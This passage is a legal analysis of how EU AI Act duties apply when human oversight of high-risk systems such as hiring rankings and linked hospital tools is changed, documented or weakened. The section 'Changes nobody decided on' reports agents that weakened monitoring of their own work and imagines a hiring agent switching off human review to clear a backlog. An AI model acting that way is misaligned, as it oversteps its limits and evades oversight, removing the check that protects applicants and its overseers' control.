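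The check against the 2% limit has to allow for errors that both readers miss. If they find 13 errors in the 1,500 applications, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.4%. If the two readers together catch 84% of planted errors, the bound rises to about 1.6%, which is still within the limit. The vendor should apply the limit separately to groups that the ranking may treat worse, such as older applicants or people with foreign qualifications. A group with 300 applications would pass with one error and fail with two. A group with too few applications stays in stage 1.

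The trigger of four errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases in the error rate. If the ranking is still wrong for 1% of these applicants and recruiters catch 60% of the errors they read, only about one sample of 150 in every 75 will reach the trigger by chance. If the error rate rises to 5%, about two samples in three will reach it.

Some events should return the system to stage 1 without waiting for a sample. These include a new version of the ranking, its use for a new kind of job or in a new language, and recruiters catching less than 50% of planted errors. At every stage, recruiters must be able to pause the ranking, and a manager must monitor the totals for each group. Otherwise the later stages would fail to comply with Article 14, however accurate the ranking was.

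From the start, the vendor's description of the intended purpose has to cover both recommending and sending rejections, and its instructions must tell the retailer what each stage requires. The plan also can't settle whether the rejections comply with data protection law. Rejections in stages 2 and 3 are solely automated when sent, so a retailer without a ground under Article 22 of the GDPR has to stay in stage 1.

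The vendor can have the software restore the confirmation step automatically when a trigger is met, but the retailer must still have people to read the applications. Going back from stage 3 to stage 1 adds 1,350 applications to read for every 10,000 received, or about 113 hours of work at five minutes each. If the retailer has cut its recruiting staff to match the lighter workload, the recruiters will have to rush, and the restored check will catch fewer errors than the one the vendor assessed.

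## Changes made by deployers, suppliers and the system itself

A retailer may have too few recruiters to carry out the check that its vendor assessed. The consequences depend on whether the retailer has substantially modified the system, which would make it the provider, or has only breached Article 26 by not applying the prescribed oversight.

### How a deployer becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, lists three ways in which a deployer, or any other outside party, takes on the provider's obligations:

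- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the retailer pays a contractor to rewrite the ranking software so that rejections go out without confirmation, the retailer has to do what the vendor did before release, from the risk assessment to the CE mark, even though it may never have seen the software's training data.

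The vendor stops being the provider, but only of "that specific AI system", which most naturally means the retailer's modified copy. It must also help the retailer, and since July 2026 Article 25(2) has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A retailer designing a new check especially needs to know the failure modes, because its recruiters have to look for them. The two companies may well disagree about how much the vendor must reveal, since Article 25 also protects trade secrets.

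A provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The hiring vendor can't use this exception because its system is already high-risk, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could. In one of CERRE's examples, a company uses a chatbot to build a tool that ranks CVs, and becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The company has no assessed oversight measures to start from, and may have to design them without the chatbot maker's help.

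CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the modification. The vendor might therefore keep sending updates designed around a confirmation step that the retailer has deleted. A contract can require the retailer to notify the vendor, and can settle which company pays for what. But it probably can't keep the vendor as the provider after a substantial modification, because the rule on rebranding is the only part of Article 25 that mentions contracts allocating the obligations differently.

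### Cutting the number of reviewers

Suppose the retailer cuts its recruiters from ten to four. The four still confirm all 4,000 marked applications, but each now handles 1,000 instead of 400 and spends two minutes per application instead of five.

The retailer's permanent staff cut is arguably a substantial modification. CERRE's list of changes that may affect compliance includes changes to oversight arrangements, and this change is lasting, unlike a temporary shortage during a busy week. The retailer now runs the system in a way that nobody has assessed. Making the retailer the provider would place the duty to assess the system on the only company that can restore the staff.

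The main argument against this comes from Article 25(2). If cutting recruiters made the retailer the provider, the vendor would no longer be the provider of the retailer's copy. It would have to help the retailer, but would no longer have a provider's duty to monitor that copy and correct its faults. Applicants would lose that protection along with most of the human check. Article 26 already covers the staffing of oversight, and if the cut were treated as a breach of that article, the retailer could be fined as much as for a breach of the provider's duties.

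These arguments seem stronger. The cut should count as a breach of Article 26 if four recruiters can't do what the instructions require or lack the support they need. The retailer's freedom to organise its own staff doesn't excuse such a breach.

If the retailer also installs a script that presses the confirm button for the recruiters, the change is much easier to call a modification of the system. The vendor's own code is unchanged, but a machine now does what the vendor's assessment assigned to a person.

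### Moving the cut-off in the vendor's interface

The settings in CERRE's recruitment example affect overseers in different ways. By itself, a lower shortlist cut-off may help them. If the system marks 3,000 applications for rejection instead of 4,000, the same recruiters have a third more time for each. A higher cut-off that marked 5,000 would cut the time for each by a fifth. New scoring weights can create errors that the recruiters haven't learned to spot. For instance, doubling the weight on unbroken employment could lower the scores of parents returning to work.

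Choosing settings looks like ordinary use, and the Commission's November 2026 guidelines on the Act's transparency rules give this some support. *Label Me This* (2026), an article by the law firm Jones Walker, says they describe a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used. The article concludes that a brand that sets parameters for AI-made advertising is likely to be a deployer. But the guidelines' description was meant to distinguish deployers from companies that merely commission work, so it doesn't settle when a deployer becomes a provider.

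The opposing argument is that an interface can allow combinations of settings the vendor never tested. If an untested combination makes the vendor's evidence unreliable, it fits the definition of a substantial modification, regardless of who chose it.

The instructions are the best dividing line. A retailer that keeps a setting within the range they permit is using the system as intended. A retailer that goes outside the range breaches Article 26, and may also become the provider if the new setting affects compliance. If the instructions give no range, a retailer shouldn't become the provider just by using an ordinary menu. The fault is mainly the vendor's, because it offered the control and could have limited it to the values it had tested.

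### When the system gives overseers a harder task

The errors recruiters have to catch can change even if their screen, time and authority stay the same. In another of CERRE's variants, the vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model inside the hiring system with a newer version, and the replacement significantly affects accuracy. Suppose the old model made 400 obvious errors, such as scrambled CVs, and 100 subtle ones, such as undervaluing part-time work. The new model makes fewer errors overall, but most of them are subtle. The catch rates below are invented, and the rate for each kind of error is the same with both models.

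| | Obvious errors (70% caught) | Subtle errors (20% caught) | Errors in total | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 400 | 100 | 500 | 200 |
| New model | 50 | 250 | 300 | 215 |

The new model makes 40% fewer errors, but slightly more wrongful rejections go uncaught because the overall catch rate has fallen from 60% to 28%, even though recruiters are working the same way as before. A vendor that tests only the model's accuracy would call the new model an improvement.

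The vendor decides on such a swap and has to judge whether it is a substantial modification. Responsibility is less clear if the vendor accesses the model over the internet and the model's supplier replaces it. Read literally, Article 25(1)(b) could make the supplier the provider of the hiring system, because it applies to any third party that makes a substantial modification. That would be strange, since the supplier may not know the hiring system exists. It makes more sense to hold the vendor responsible, because it sells the system under its own name and chose a component that somebody else can change.

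The vendor can protect itself through the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amending law, extended this rule to suppliers of AI models. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. This should include advance notice of a new model and enough time to test it with recruiters before the supplier withdraws the old one. Suppliers that make tools public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless those tools are general-purpose models.

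Retraining can have similar effects. CERRE describes a human resources department that regularly retrains its ranking system on the latest twelve months of applications, and notes that performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the retraining also treats the recruiters' decisions as correct results, the next version is trained on every wrongful rejection they confirmed. Bias that they missed one year could then become harder to see the next. A vendor that offers retraining should therefore assess it in advance and limit how far each group's results may shift.

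A rise in applications can reduce the time recruiters have to review each rejection. If applications go up from 10,000 to 15,000 and the share marked for rejection stays the same, the recruiters have 6,000 to confirm instead of 4,000. Without more staff, the time for each falls from five minutes to three minutes and 20 seconds. Nobody has modified the system, so the retailer, as deployer, has to respond by adding recruiters or letting rejections wait. The vendor can help by designing the queue so that applications stay in it until someone reads them, however long the queue gets.

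New tools can weaken a check by letting the system take actions the check doesn't cover. Suppose the vendor connects the ranking system to the retailer's calendar and lets it invite applicants to interviews by itself. Recruiters still confirm every rejection, but the system may fill all the interview slots before they reach the marked applications, leaving no interview to offer an applicant they reinstate. CERRE gives added tools and greater autonomy as an example of a change that can affect compliance, so the vendor would probably need a new assessment unless it had planned for the change.

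The Commission's draft classification guidelines treat systems that jointly influence a decision as one system, so the vendor would struggle to argue that the calendar assistant is a separate product without a high-risk use. Arthur Cox reports that the same approach applies to agentic systems (AI that plans and carries out actions itself) where their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

### Four linked systems in a hospital

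CERRE's hospital example has four linked systems, each from a different vendor. The hospital's clinical information system passes results between them. A planned update recalibrates System A on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people but can make another system's alerts less reliable.

| System | What it does | Who oversees it in practice | What the update to A may change |
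|---|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates the risk of death within 30 days and of major complications before surgery | Physicians planning the operation | Similar patients get different ratings from before |
| B | Suggests anaesthetic doses, more cautiously for patients whom A rates as high-risk | The anaesthetist | Suggestions are more or less cautious than the anaesthetist expects |
| C | Alerts ward staff when a patient gets worse, with tighter thresholds for high-risk patients | Nurses | Alerts come more often, or later |
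| D | Helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates | Bed managers | Priorities shift for no visible reason |

The last two columns extend CERRE's example, which doesn't describe the overseers. Suppose each high-risk patient on the ward sets off six alerts a shift and each low-risk patient two. With 10 high-risk and 20 low-risk patients, nurses deal with 100 alerts a shift. If the update moves five patients from low to high risk, nurses get 120 alerts and have less time for each. If it moves five from high to low, they get 80, but the alerts for those five now come only at a more serious stage.

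The new ratings could all be correct and still cause harm. Vendor C chose its looser thresholds for patients whom the old version of System A rated low-risk. The low-risk group now includes patients whom the old version would have rated high-risk, and nobody has tested whether the looser thresholds are safe for them.

The nurses would find the change hard to notice because they see one alert at a time, and a quieter ward looks like good news. Vendor A knows about the update but may not know that other systems use its ratings. Article 72 requires providers to monitor, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems after release, so vendor A should at least ask its customers which systems receive its ratings.

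Vendor C designed its thresholds to depend on A's ratings, so it should state what mix of ratings it tested, and its software should warn users when the share of patients rated high-risk moves outside the tested range. Vendor C also needs to be told about updates to A. Article 25(4) could secure this if vendor A counts as C's supplier, but if the hospital connected the systems itself, the two vendors may have no contract at all.

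The hospital should have the main duty to notice, because it knows how all four systems connect. The European Commission's text of Article 26(4) supports this by requiring a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A's ratings are input data for B and C. The hospital could make one person responsible for the whole chain. That person would receive every vendor's update notices, compare the number and timing of alerts before and after each update, and have the authority to ask for the old version back. The hospital can't do this if vendor A updates its system without telling anyone.

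One could go further and treat the four systems as one, borrowing the approach of the draft classification guidelines. Vendor A's update would then be a change to the combined system, and the hospital that assembled it might be its provider. The advantage is that one organisation would be in charge of oversight as a whole, but a hospital could hardly assess four companies' products each time one of them changed. CERRE leaves open who should be responsible.

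### Changes nobody decided on

An AI system that can act by itself may also change its own oversight. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their work. In the hiring example, a recruiter might tell an agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and the agent might do so by switching off the confirmation step.

The agent's removal of the human review step can legally count as a modification even though nobody chose it, because the definition in Article 3(23) doesn't require intent. But Article 25(1)(b) applies only to someone who "makes" the modification. The recruiter asked for a shorter queue, not an end to human review, so it is hard to say that the retailer made the modification. On that reading, the vendor is still the provider and has to restore the step and make sure the agent can't remove it again.

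Another view is that the retailer could be responsible, because companies are generally responsible for the tools they use and the retailer may have given the agent administrator rights. If the retailer were never responsible for the agent's changes, it could avoid responsibility by keeping its instructions vague. This argument is persuasive where the vendor's instructions forbade such access, or where the retailer discovered the change and left it in place, since leaving it was the retailer's own decision.

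In other cases the vendor seems responsible. Recital 73 describes constraints that the system itself can't override, so a hiring system that can switch off its own human check probably fell short of Article 14 when it was released. If applicants are at risk, the retailer must still suspend use and tell the vendor, whoever is at fault.

A company's use of a system can also change without anyone deciding to change it. CERRE describes human resources staff who screen candidates themselves but use a general-purpose assistant to summarise CVs, and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Suppose they gradually stop opening the CVs and read only the comparisons. The assistant now does much of the screening, but the company has not assigned anyone to oversee it because nobody thought of it as a hiring system. CERRE finds it unclear when such use makes the company a provider under Article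 25(1)(c), and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. A sensible threshold might be the point at which staff can no longer explain a rejection without the assistant's comparison.

CERRE thinks the problem is harder with assistants that plan and use tools, because they might take on a high-risk task while pursuing a broader goal. It considers Article 25(1)(c) badly suited to this, because the rule is written for cases where somebody has changed the system's purpose. Until there is guidance, a company can at least deny such an assistant access to its applicant files.

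### Fines and orders

The ceiling for fines is the same for both companies. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the amended Article 99, the fine for breaching the provider's obligations or the deployer's duties under Article 26 is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies and, since July 2026, to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A vendor of that size with a turnover of €40 million would risk at most €1.2 million.

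A retailer that becomes the provider without realising it is in a worse position than the equal ceilings suggest. It will have no conformity assessment, technical documentation or registration for its modified system, so an authority can find several breaches at once. The July amendments also allow fines for breaching Article 25(2) or (4), so the vendor risks a fine if it refuses to help the new provider or has no written agreement with its model supplier.

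Authorities can also order a company to fix the problem or have a system withdrawn from the market. National authorities will usually do this, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible, with some exceptions, where the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Under the amendments by the European Parliament and Council, a deployer outside that group stays under national supervision. If the hiring vendor built its ranking on its own model, the AI Office could investigate the software while a national authority investigates the retailer's staffing, even though the vendor and the retailer may have weakened the same check.

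The AI Office can set a deadline for restoring compliance and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It can also accept a company's commitments, such as a promise to limit each recruiter's caseload, and make them binding. Its power to act expires after five years, but for a continuing breach, such as a vendor's failure to provide a pause button, that period starts only when the breach ends.

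### Claims for damages

The new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, almost a year before the first high-risk rules apply. Recital 13, as Lexaris reproduces it, treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

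The directive has its own version of the Article 25 rule. According to the European Parliament's summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in the relevant product-safety rules, presumably Article 3(23) for a high-risk AI system. If those rules set no threshold, the directive uses a test close to the *Blue Guide*'s, which requires both an unforeseen change to the product and a new, different or greater risk. A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect.

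The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" affects who is liable for changes to settings, because the directive treats changes by others as within the manufacturer's control if it authorises or consents to them. A hospital that adjusts alert thresholds in the vendor's interface, within the permitted range, is therefore unlikely to become a manufacturer, and the vendor remains exposed to liability. Updates extend that exposure. IBF Solutions, a product-safety consultancy, points out that whether a product is defective can be judged as of a date after its release if the manufacturer retains control over it. The vendor of System A therefore can't rely on its system having been safe on the day the hospital bought it.

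If a patient suffered brain damage because System C's alert came too late after the update to System A, the patient could claim against both vendors. Vendor A would reply that its ratings had become more accurate, and Vendor C that its software hadn't changed. Neither reply would settle the claim, because a court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the one in question, including through interconnection. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, lists compulsory disclosure of evidence among the directive's new tools for claimants, which should help the patient find out what each vendor knew about the link between the systems. Having too few nurses to answer the alerts would not make the hospital a manufacturer. A claim about staffing would fall under national medical negligence law.

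The directive offers much less to a wrongly rejected job applicant, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost earnings or discrimination on their own. She would have to rely on anti-discrimination or data protection law, and her claim would usually be against the retailer, even if the vendor had weakened the check.

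## How a change to oversight is documented

Any dispute about a weakened check will depend on what the check was before and after the change. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to describe both in one document. The vendor must keep several records that each cover part of a change, but an ordinary retailer must keep little more than logs.

### The vendor's records

The vendor's main record is the technical documentation, which it must keep up to date after release. Point 2(e) of Annex IV requires an assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for. In that assessment, the hiring vendor would explain why it considers the recruiter's check sufficient, including its assumptions of five minutes per application and a catch rate of 60%. Point 3 requires a description of the measures, such as the confirmation step and the pause button. Point 6 requires a description of relevant changes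 the provider makes to the system over its lifecycle.

If a vendor updates only the description of a check, the assessment still justifies the old version. For example, if a recruiter reads one application in ten according to the description, but the assessment is still based on her reading them all, an authority can see the mismatch at once.

Point 6 is looser, because the Act doesn't define "relevant". A vendor might leave out a small change to the recruiter's screen that later turns out to matter. Listing every change to any part of the check would be safer, with a brief explanation for any the vendor considers harmless. Point 6 covers only the provider's own changes, so a retailer's staff cuts won't appear there.

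| Record | Provision | What it should show after a change to oversight | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 11 and Annex IV | The new measures, why they are sufficient, and what changed | Ten years after release |
| Instructions for use | Article 13 | What recruiters must now do | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Quality management documents | Article 17(1)(a) | The procedure that the vendor follows for modifications | Ten years after release |
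| Post-market monitoring plan | Article 72 | How the vendor will find out whether the new check works | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Logs that the vendor controls | Articles 12 and 19 | What the system and the recruiters did before and after | Six months |

The ten-year period in Article 18 starts when the provider releases the system, even for records of later changes. Suppose the vendor releases its system in January 2028 and rewords a warning on the recruiter's screen in June 2037. If the rewording isn't a substantial modification, the vendor may delete the record of it seven months later, even if retailers are still using the system. A substantial modification legally creates a new system, so it presumably starts a new ten-year period.

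*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the rules in July 2026, changed few of these duties. It left Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 as they were, but gave small mid-caps the option of simplified technical documentation, which small and medium-sized companies already had. Companies that choose this option must use a form that the Commission will provide. The form could reduce the assessment of oversight to a few lines, so a small vendor would be wise to keep its test results as well.

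The amendments also ended the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. The European Union explains in a recital that the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a copy of the Act with all the changes marked.

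### The quality management standard

Article 17(1)(a) requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications, but doesn't specify what the procedures should contain. The European standard EN 18286:2026 now does. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as the first published standard supporting the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. The standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard can therefore claim a presumption of conformity with the rules it covers.

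CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft matches the standard to Article 17(1), to the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires up-to-date technical documentation, and to Article 72 on monitoring, but not to Article 14. For one part of Article 17(1), the provider must also have a risk management system that complies with Article 9. A vendor that follows the standard can therefore expect an authority to start by assuming that it has a proper procedure for changing the recruiter's check, but not that the changed check is good enough.

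The October 2025 draft describes the change process in clause 9.3, though the final text may differ. The provider controls planned changes and reviews the consequences of unintended ones. In both cases it uses its risk management system to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. It must then address any harm to compliance, any gap in monitoring, and any risk that it had not documented and accepted at the previous conformity assessment. Finally, it updates its documents, and the technical documentation has to reflect every version of the system.

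The draft also requires the provider to validate a modified system before releasing it, even if the modification isn't substantial. For a new confirmation screen, that should include testing it with recruiters as well as checking that the buttons work. Whoever approved the original document must approve changes to it, unless the provider designates someone else with access to the relevant background. The provider must also be able to trace each version to the companies that received it. This lets the provider warn the right retailers if a faulty update hides the pause button.

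The CEN-CENELEC draft would also close the gap in Article 18 by having providers keep documents for at least the lifetime of the system.

The draft is weaker than the Act on changes planned in advance. Annex IV requires a detailed description of any changes the provider has pre-determined. The draft only suggests that the technical documentation could cover the expected effect on performance, a step-by-step procedure with numerical limits, and the combined effect of all the planned changes. These are good suggestions, but because they are optional, a vendor that did only what the draft makes compulsory could fall short of the Act.

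Clause 9.3 concerns changes to AI systems, so it is doubtful whether "unintended changes" include a recruiter who gradually stops opening applications. The draft's monitoring clause is more useful here because it requires the provider to track, with qualitative or quantitative indicators, whether its measures against risk are working. If the provider can't do this without the deployer's help, it must include any monitoring requirements needed to reduce risk in the instructions for use. The vendor could, for instance, instruct the retailer to report each month how many planted errors its recruiters caught, and Article 26 would then oblige the retailer to do so.

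### Logs

Under Article 12(2)(a), a high-risk system must be able to record events that help identify situations that may create a risk or lead to a substantial modification. The logs must also support the provider's monitoring after release and the deployer's monitoring. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the draft European standard on logging, has a separate section on the events to log for each of these purposes, including one on events that indicate potential substantial modifications. It also has a heading on continually reassessing which events to log.

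Some changes to oversight are easy to log. If someone switches off the confirmation step in the settings, the software can record who did it and when. But if a manager tells recruiters in a meeting to stop overriding the ranking, the software can record only the effects, such as fewer overrides.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard on logging that the European draft refers to, describes what an entry can contain: a time, a source, a type of event, the data themselves and an indication of severity. One of its examples of an event type is a user override. For the hiring system, recording overrides alone would not be enough. Without the confirmations, nobody can calculate an override rate, and without the time at which a recruiter opened an application, nobody can tell a careful confirmation from a quick click. A useful entry would therefore contain:

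- the version of the ranking and the settings in force
- when the recruiter opened the application itself, as opposed to the page with the score
- what the ranking proposed
- what the recruiter decided, and when

Under the draft, the technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing which events to log and specify how the system interacts with human controllers. The choice of events deserves the same scrutiny as the recruiter's screen, because an update that stops recording opening times doesn't change the check itself but removes the means of noticing when it weakens. CEN-CENELEC acknowledges in the draft that developers often can't know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that logging has costs and can slow a system down.

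Logs kept for only the six-month minimum can be too recent to show how the check worked before a change. Suppose the retailer cuts review time in January and an authority starts asking questions in September. If the retailer deletes each log after six months, its oldest entries are from March, so it has no evidence of how recruiters worked before the cut. Before changing oversight, a company should save monthly totals for the previous half-year. Totals that don't identify applicants or recruiters also raise fewer data protection problems than the full logs.

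### The retailer's records

The retailer, too, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Where relevant, it must also pass information from its monitoring to the vendor. But if nobody notices a risk, neither this duty nor the duty to report risks and serious incidents clearly requires the retailer to tell the vendor that it has halved the number of recruiters. A vendor that wants to know about such changes should ask for notice in the instructions or the contract.

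Deployers covered by Article 27 have a more specific duty, because their fundamental rights assessment must describe the oversight. Suppose a city council used the same ranking to hire bus drivers. If the council considered that description out of date, for instance because its recruiters now read only a sample, it would have to update the description. This is the closest the Act comes to expressly requiring a deployer to record a change in oversight. The council must send the results of its first assessment to the market surveillance authority, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to send an update.

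The retailer isn't subject to Article 27, but it very probably needs a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, because it uses software to score people for decisions that significantly affect them. It must review that assessment at least when the risk changes, and a much weaker human check changes the risk. The amended Article 27 lets deployers that need both assessments refer to the data protection assessment in the fundamental rights one, so the council could describe its recruiters' work once.

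In its guide, AESIA suggests two further documents for deployers, one explaining how much autonomy the deployer gives the system and the other setting out the procedure for overseeing it at that level. The provider would describe in its manuals the mechanisms that make each level possible and how to stop the system. These documents aren't compulsory, but they would be a good place for the retailer to record that recruiters now review some rejections after they go out instead of before.

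EN 18286 is for providers, so a retailer that wants a formal system for managing changes might instead use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires them to control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and repeat their risk assessments when significant changes occur. An outside body can certify that an organisation follows the standard, but certification brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A vendor also should not treat ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute for EN 18286, because CEN-CENELEC's draft comparison of the two lists no ISO/IEC 42001 counterpart for the clause that contains the change process.

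### A change record for the hiring system

Suppose several retailers ask the vendor to replace full review with a 10% sample. By the earlier error calculation, if recruiters read only a random tenth of the marked applications, 270 more wrongful rejections per 10,000 applications will get through. That exceeds the vendor's limit of 50, so the vendor should refuse. It should still keep a record of the proposal and the refusal, because the record shows that the limit has some effect and may stop a colleague from making the same proposal a year later.

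The vendor then considers a narrower change, which applies only when an applicant plainly lacks something the job requires, such as a forklift licence. It did not plan this change in its first conformity assessment. The figures in the record below are invented, and application counts are per 10,000 received.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Hiring system, version 3.2, to become version 4.0 |
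| Old state | A recruiter reads all 4,000 marked applications and confirms each rejection before it goes out. |
| New state | The system itself rejects applicants who plainly lack a requirement and have no foreign qualifications (about 1,200 of the 4,000). Within two working days, while the job is still open, a recruiter reads a random 10% of these applications. A recruiter also reads every rejection that an applicant challenges. Recruiters still confirm the other 2,800 rejections beforehand. |
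| Reason | Recruiters spend about 100 hours reading these 1,200 applications, and the ranking is nearly always right about them. The change saves about 90 of those hours. |
| What recruiters lose | They can reverse these rejections but can't stop them from going out, and they no longer see 90% of them. The pause button and the totals by group stay the same. |
| Risks affected | The system may wrongly reject suitable applicants, mainly by misreading CVs, and may do so more often in some groups. The vendor expects about 6 more uncorrected errors, and at most about 10. Its limit is 50. |
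| Tests of the ranking | Two recruiters separately read 1,500 applications that lacked a requirement, without seeing the ranking's result. They found 13 wrongful rejections. Together they had caught 42 of 50 planted errors (84%). |
| Results by group | Four of the 13 errors affected the 300 applicants with foreign qualifications. The true error rate for this group could be 3.6%, above the vendor's limit of 2%, so the vendor excluded the group from the change. For the other 1,200 applicants, the rate is at most about 1.6%. For those over 50, it is at most 1.9%. |
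| Test of the remaining check | Recruiters caught 60 of 100 planted errors with version 3.2 and 61 of 100 with version 4.0. |
| Legal classification | Substantial modification. The vendor did not foresee the change in its first assessment. The system now sends some rejections itself, which modifies its assessed purpose, and the earlier evidence covers only recruiters who confirm every rejection. |
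| Conformity assessment | The vendor completed a new assessment by internal control on 2 April 2029, before release. |
| Data protection | The new rejections are solely automated. Only retailers with a ground under Article 22 of the GDPR may switch the function on. It is off by default. |
| Approver | The head of product safety, who also approved the original oversight measures. The sales director, who proposed the change, had no vote. |
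| Documents updated | Risk assessment, technical documentation, instructions for use, declaration of conformity and entry in the EU database |
| Notices | The vendor sends retailers the new instructions four weeks before release. Each retailer confirms its legal ground and names the people who will read the sample. Retailers tell applicants that software makes some rejections and how to challenge one. |
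| Monitoring | Each month, retailers report the errors found in the sample, rejections by group, successful challenges and the share of planted errors caught. |
| Conditions for reversal | The confirmation step returns if recruiters find three or more errors in a sample of 120, or catch fewer than half of the planted errors. It also returns for a new version of the ranking, a new kind of job or a new language. |
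| Ability to reverse | Each retailer has named staff who can take on 90 more hours of reading. |
| Evidence kept | Monthly totals for the six months before the change, and the full test results |

The classification follows the decision sequence for substantial modifications. If the vendor had included the sample in a staged plan and assessed it before the first release, this entry would cite the plan and show that the system had met the plan's conditions, and the rest of the record would be much the same.

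The vendor estimates that the 1,200 applications contain about 11 wrongful rejections, including those that both readers missed. Recruiters who read everything would correct six or seven of them, and recruiters who read a tenth will correct fewer than one. About one sample in 40 would reach the trigger of three errors by chance. If the ranking's error rate for these applicants rose to 5%, about seven in ten would.

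The results by group changed the decision. If all 1,500 applications had been assessed only as a whole, the ranking would have met the 2% limit, and applicants with foreign qualifications would have lost the check they most needed. A record with only the overall figure would not have shown this problem.

Calculating some results by group requires sensitive data. A vendor can usually use ages for such a test, but ethnic origin and disability are special categories of data that the GDPR protects more strictly. The European Union's new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic data, must be insufficient, and the provider must record why using the sensitive data was strictly necessary and delete them once it has corrected the bias. A vendor may find necessity hard to prove because it can often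 test with fictitious applications under names that suggest different origins. The rule is more useful for errors that appear only in real CVs.

### A quota that leaves no trace

A change to oversight is recorded only if somebody decides that it is a change. Suppose an area manager at the retailer emails the recruiters a new quota of 30 applications an hour. They had been reading about 12 an hour, so their time for each application falls from about five minutes to two.

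The quota is missing from nearly every record. The vendor has no new version to document and doesn't know about the email. The software still reports that a recruiter confirmed 100% of rejections. The retailer's lawyers might have noticed that the instructions specify five minutes per application, but nobody asked them, because the manager sees the quota as a matter of staff performance. The data protection assessment was correct when the retailer wrote it, but it hasn't been updated.

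The effects can still show up in figures that the logs make available. Those in the table are invented.

| Signal | Month before | Month after | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from opening an application to deciding | 4 min 50 s | 1 min 55 s | Shorter applications or simpler jobs |
| Rejections confirmed without opening the application | 2% | 31% | A fault in the logging |
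| Overrides | 11% | 4% | A more accurate ranking |
| Planted errors caught | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Harder planted errors |

Each figure alone could change for an innocent reason. But if four change in the same month while the ranking and the jobs stay the same, there should be an explanation, and a manager who asks the recruiters will probably learn about the quota within minutes.

Some signals are easier to distort than others. Recruiters who know that the software measures time can open ten applications at once and let them sit, so a long reading time proves little, though a very short one is better evidence. Results from planted errors are the hardest to fake, since a recruiter can't pass the test without finding the error. Team totals are enough for the retailer to notice a quota, and they avoid turning a check on the software into surveillance of individual recruiters.

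The retailer could also catch such changes in advance by requiring managers to send a short form to whoever is responsible for the system before they change recruiters' targets, numbers, training or authority. Some managers won't realise that their change needs a form, so recruiters also need a way to report it. CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 includes a reporting process adapted from ISO/IEC 42001, with options for confidentiality or anonymity and protection from reprisals. That process is optional and covers people who work for the provider, so the retailer would have to set up its own.

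### Whether records prove that oversight works

A company can have complete records even if its overseers catch nothing. Cigna's doctors signed every denial, so a file of signatures would have suggested careful medical review. Most of the documents described here have the same limitation. An approval shows that someone approved a change, and a training certificate shows that a recruiter attended a course, but neither shows that anyone found a wrongful rejection.

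CEN-CENELEC's draft standard only partly answers the objection. It defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves the planned results, so following procedure alone shouldn't be enough. But the provider largely chooses its own indicators. It could choose the share of rejections that a recruiter confirmed, which stays at 100% however little the recruiters read.

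Records are still useful, as the Cigna case shows. The doctors' signatures were misleading, but ProPublica exposed the practice through their average time per claim, which it found in internal company documents. Records are most useful when they include facts that could count against the company, such as when a reviewer opened a file, which tests failed and which proposals were refused. "Review completed" is a conclusion that nobody can check later without the facts behind it.

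Direct evidence has to come from testing the overseers. The forced-error exercise in AESIA's guide produces this evidence if the company records how many errors it planted, what kind they were, and how many the staff caught. The company should write down the pass mark before the test, and someone other than the person who wants the change should run the test. Otherwise the company can see a catch rate of 45% and then decide that it is acceptable.

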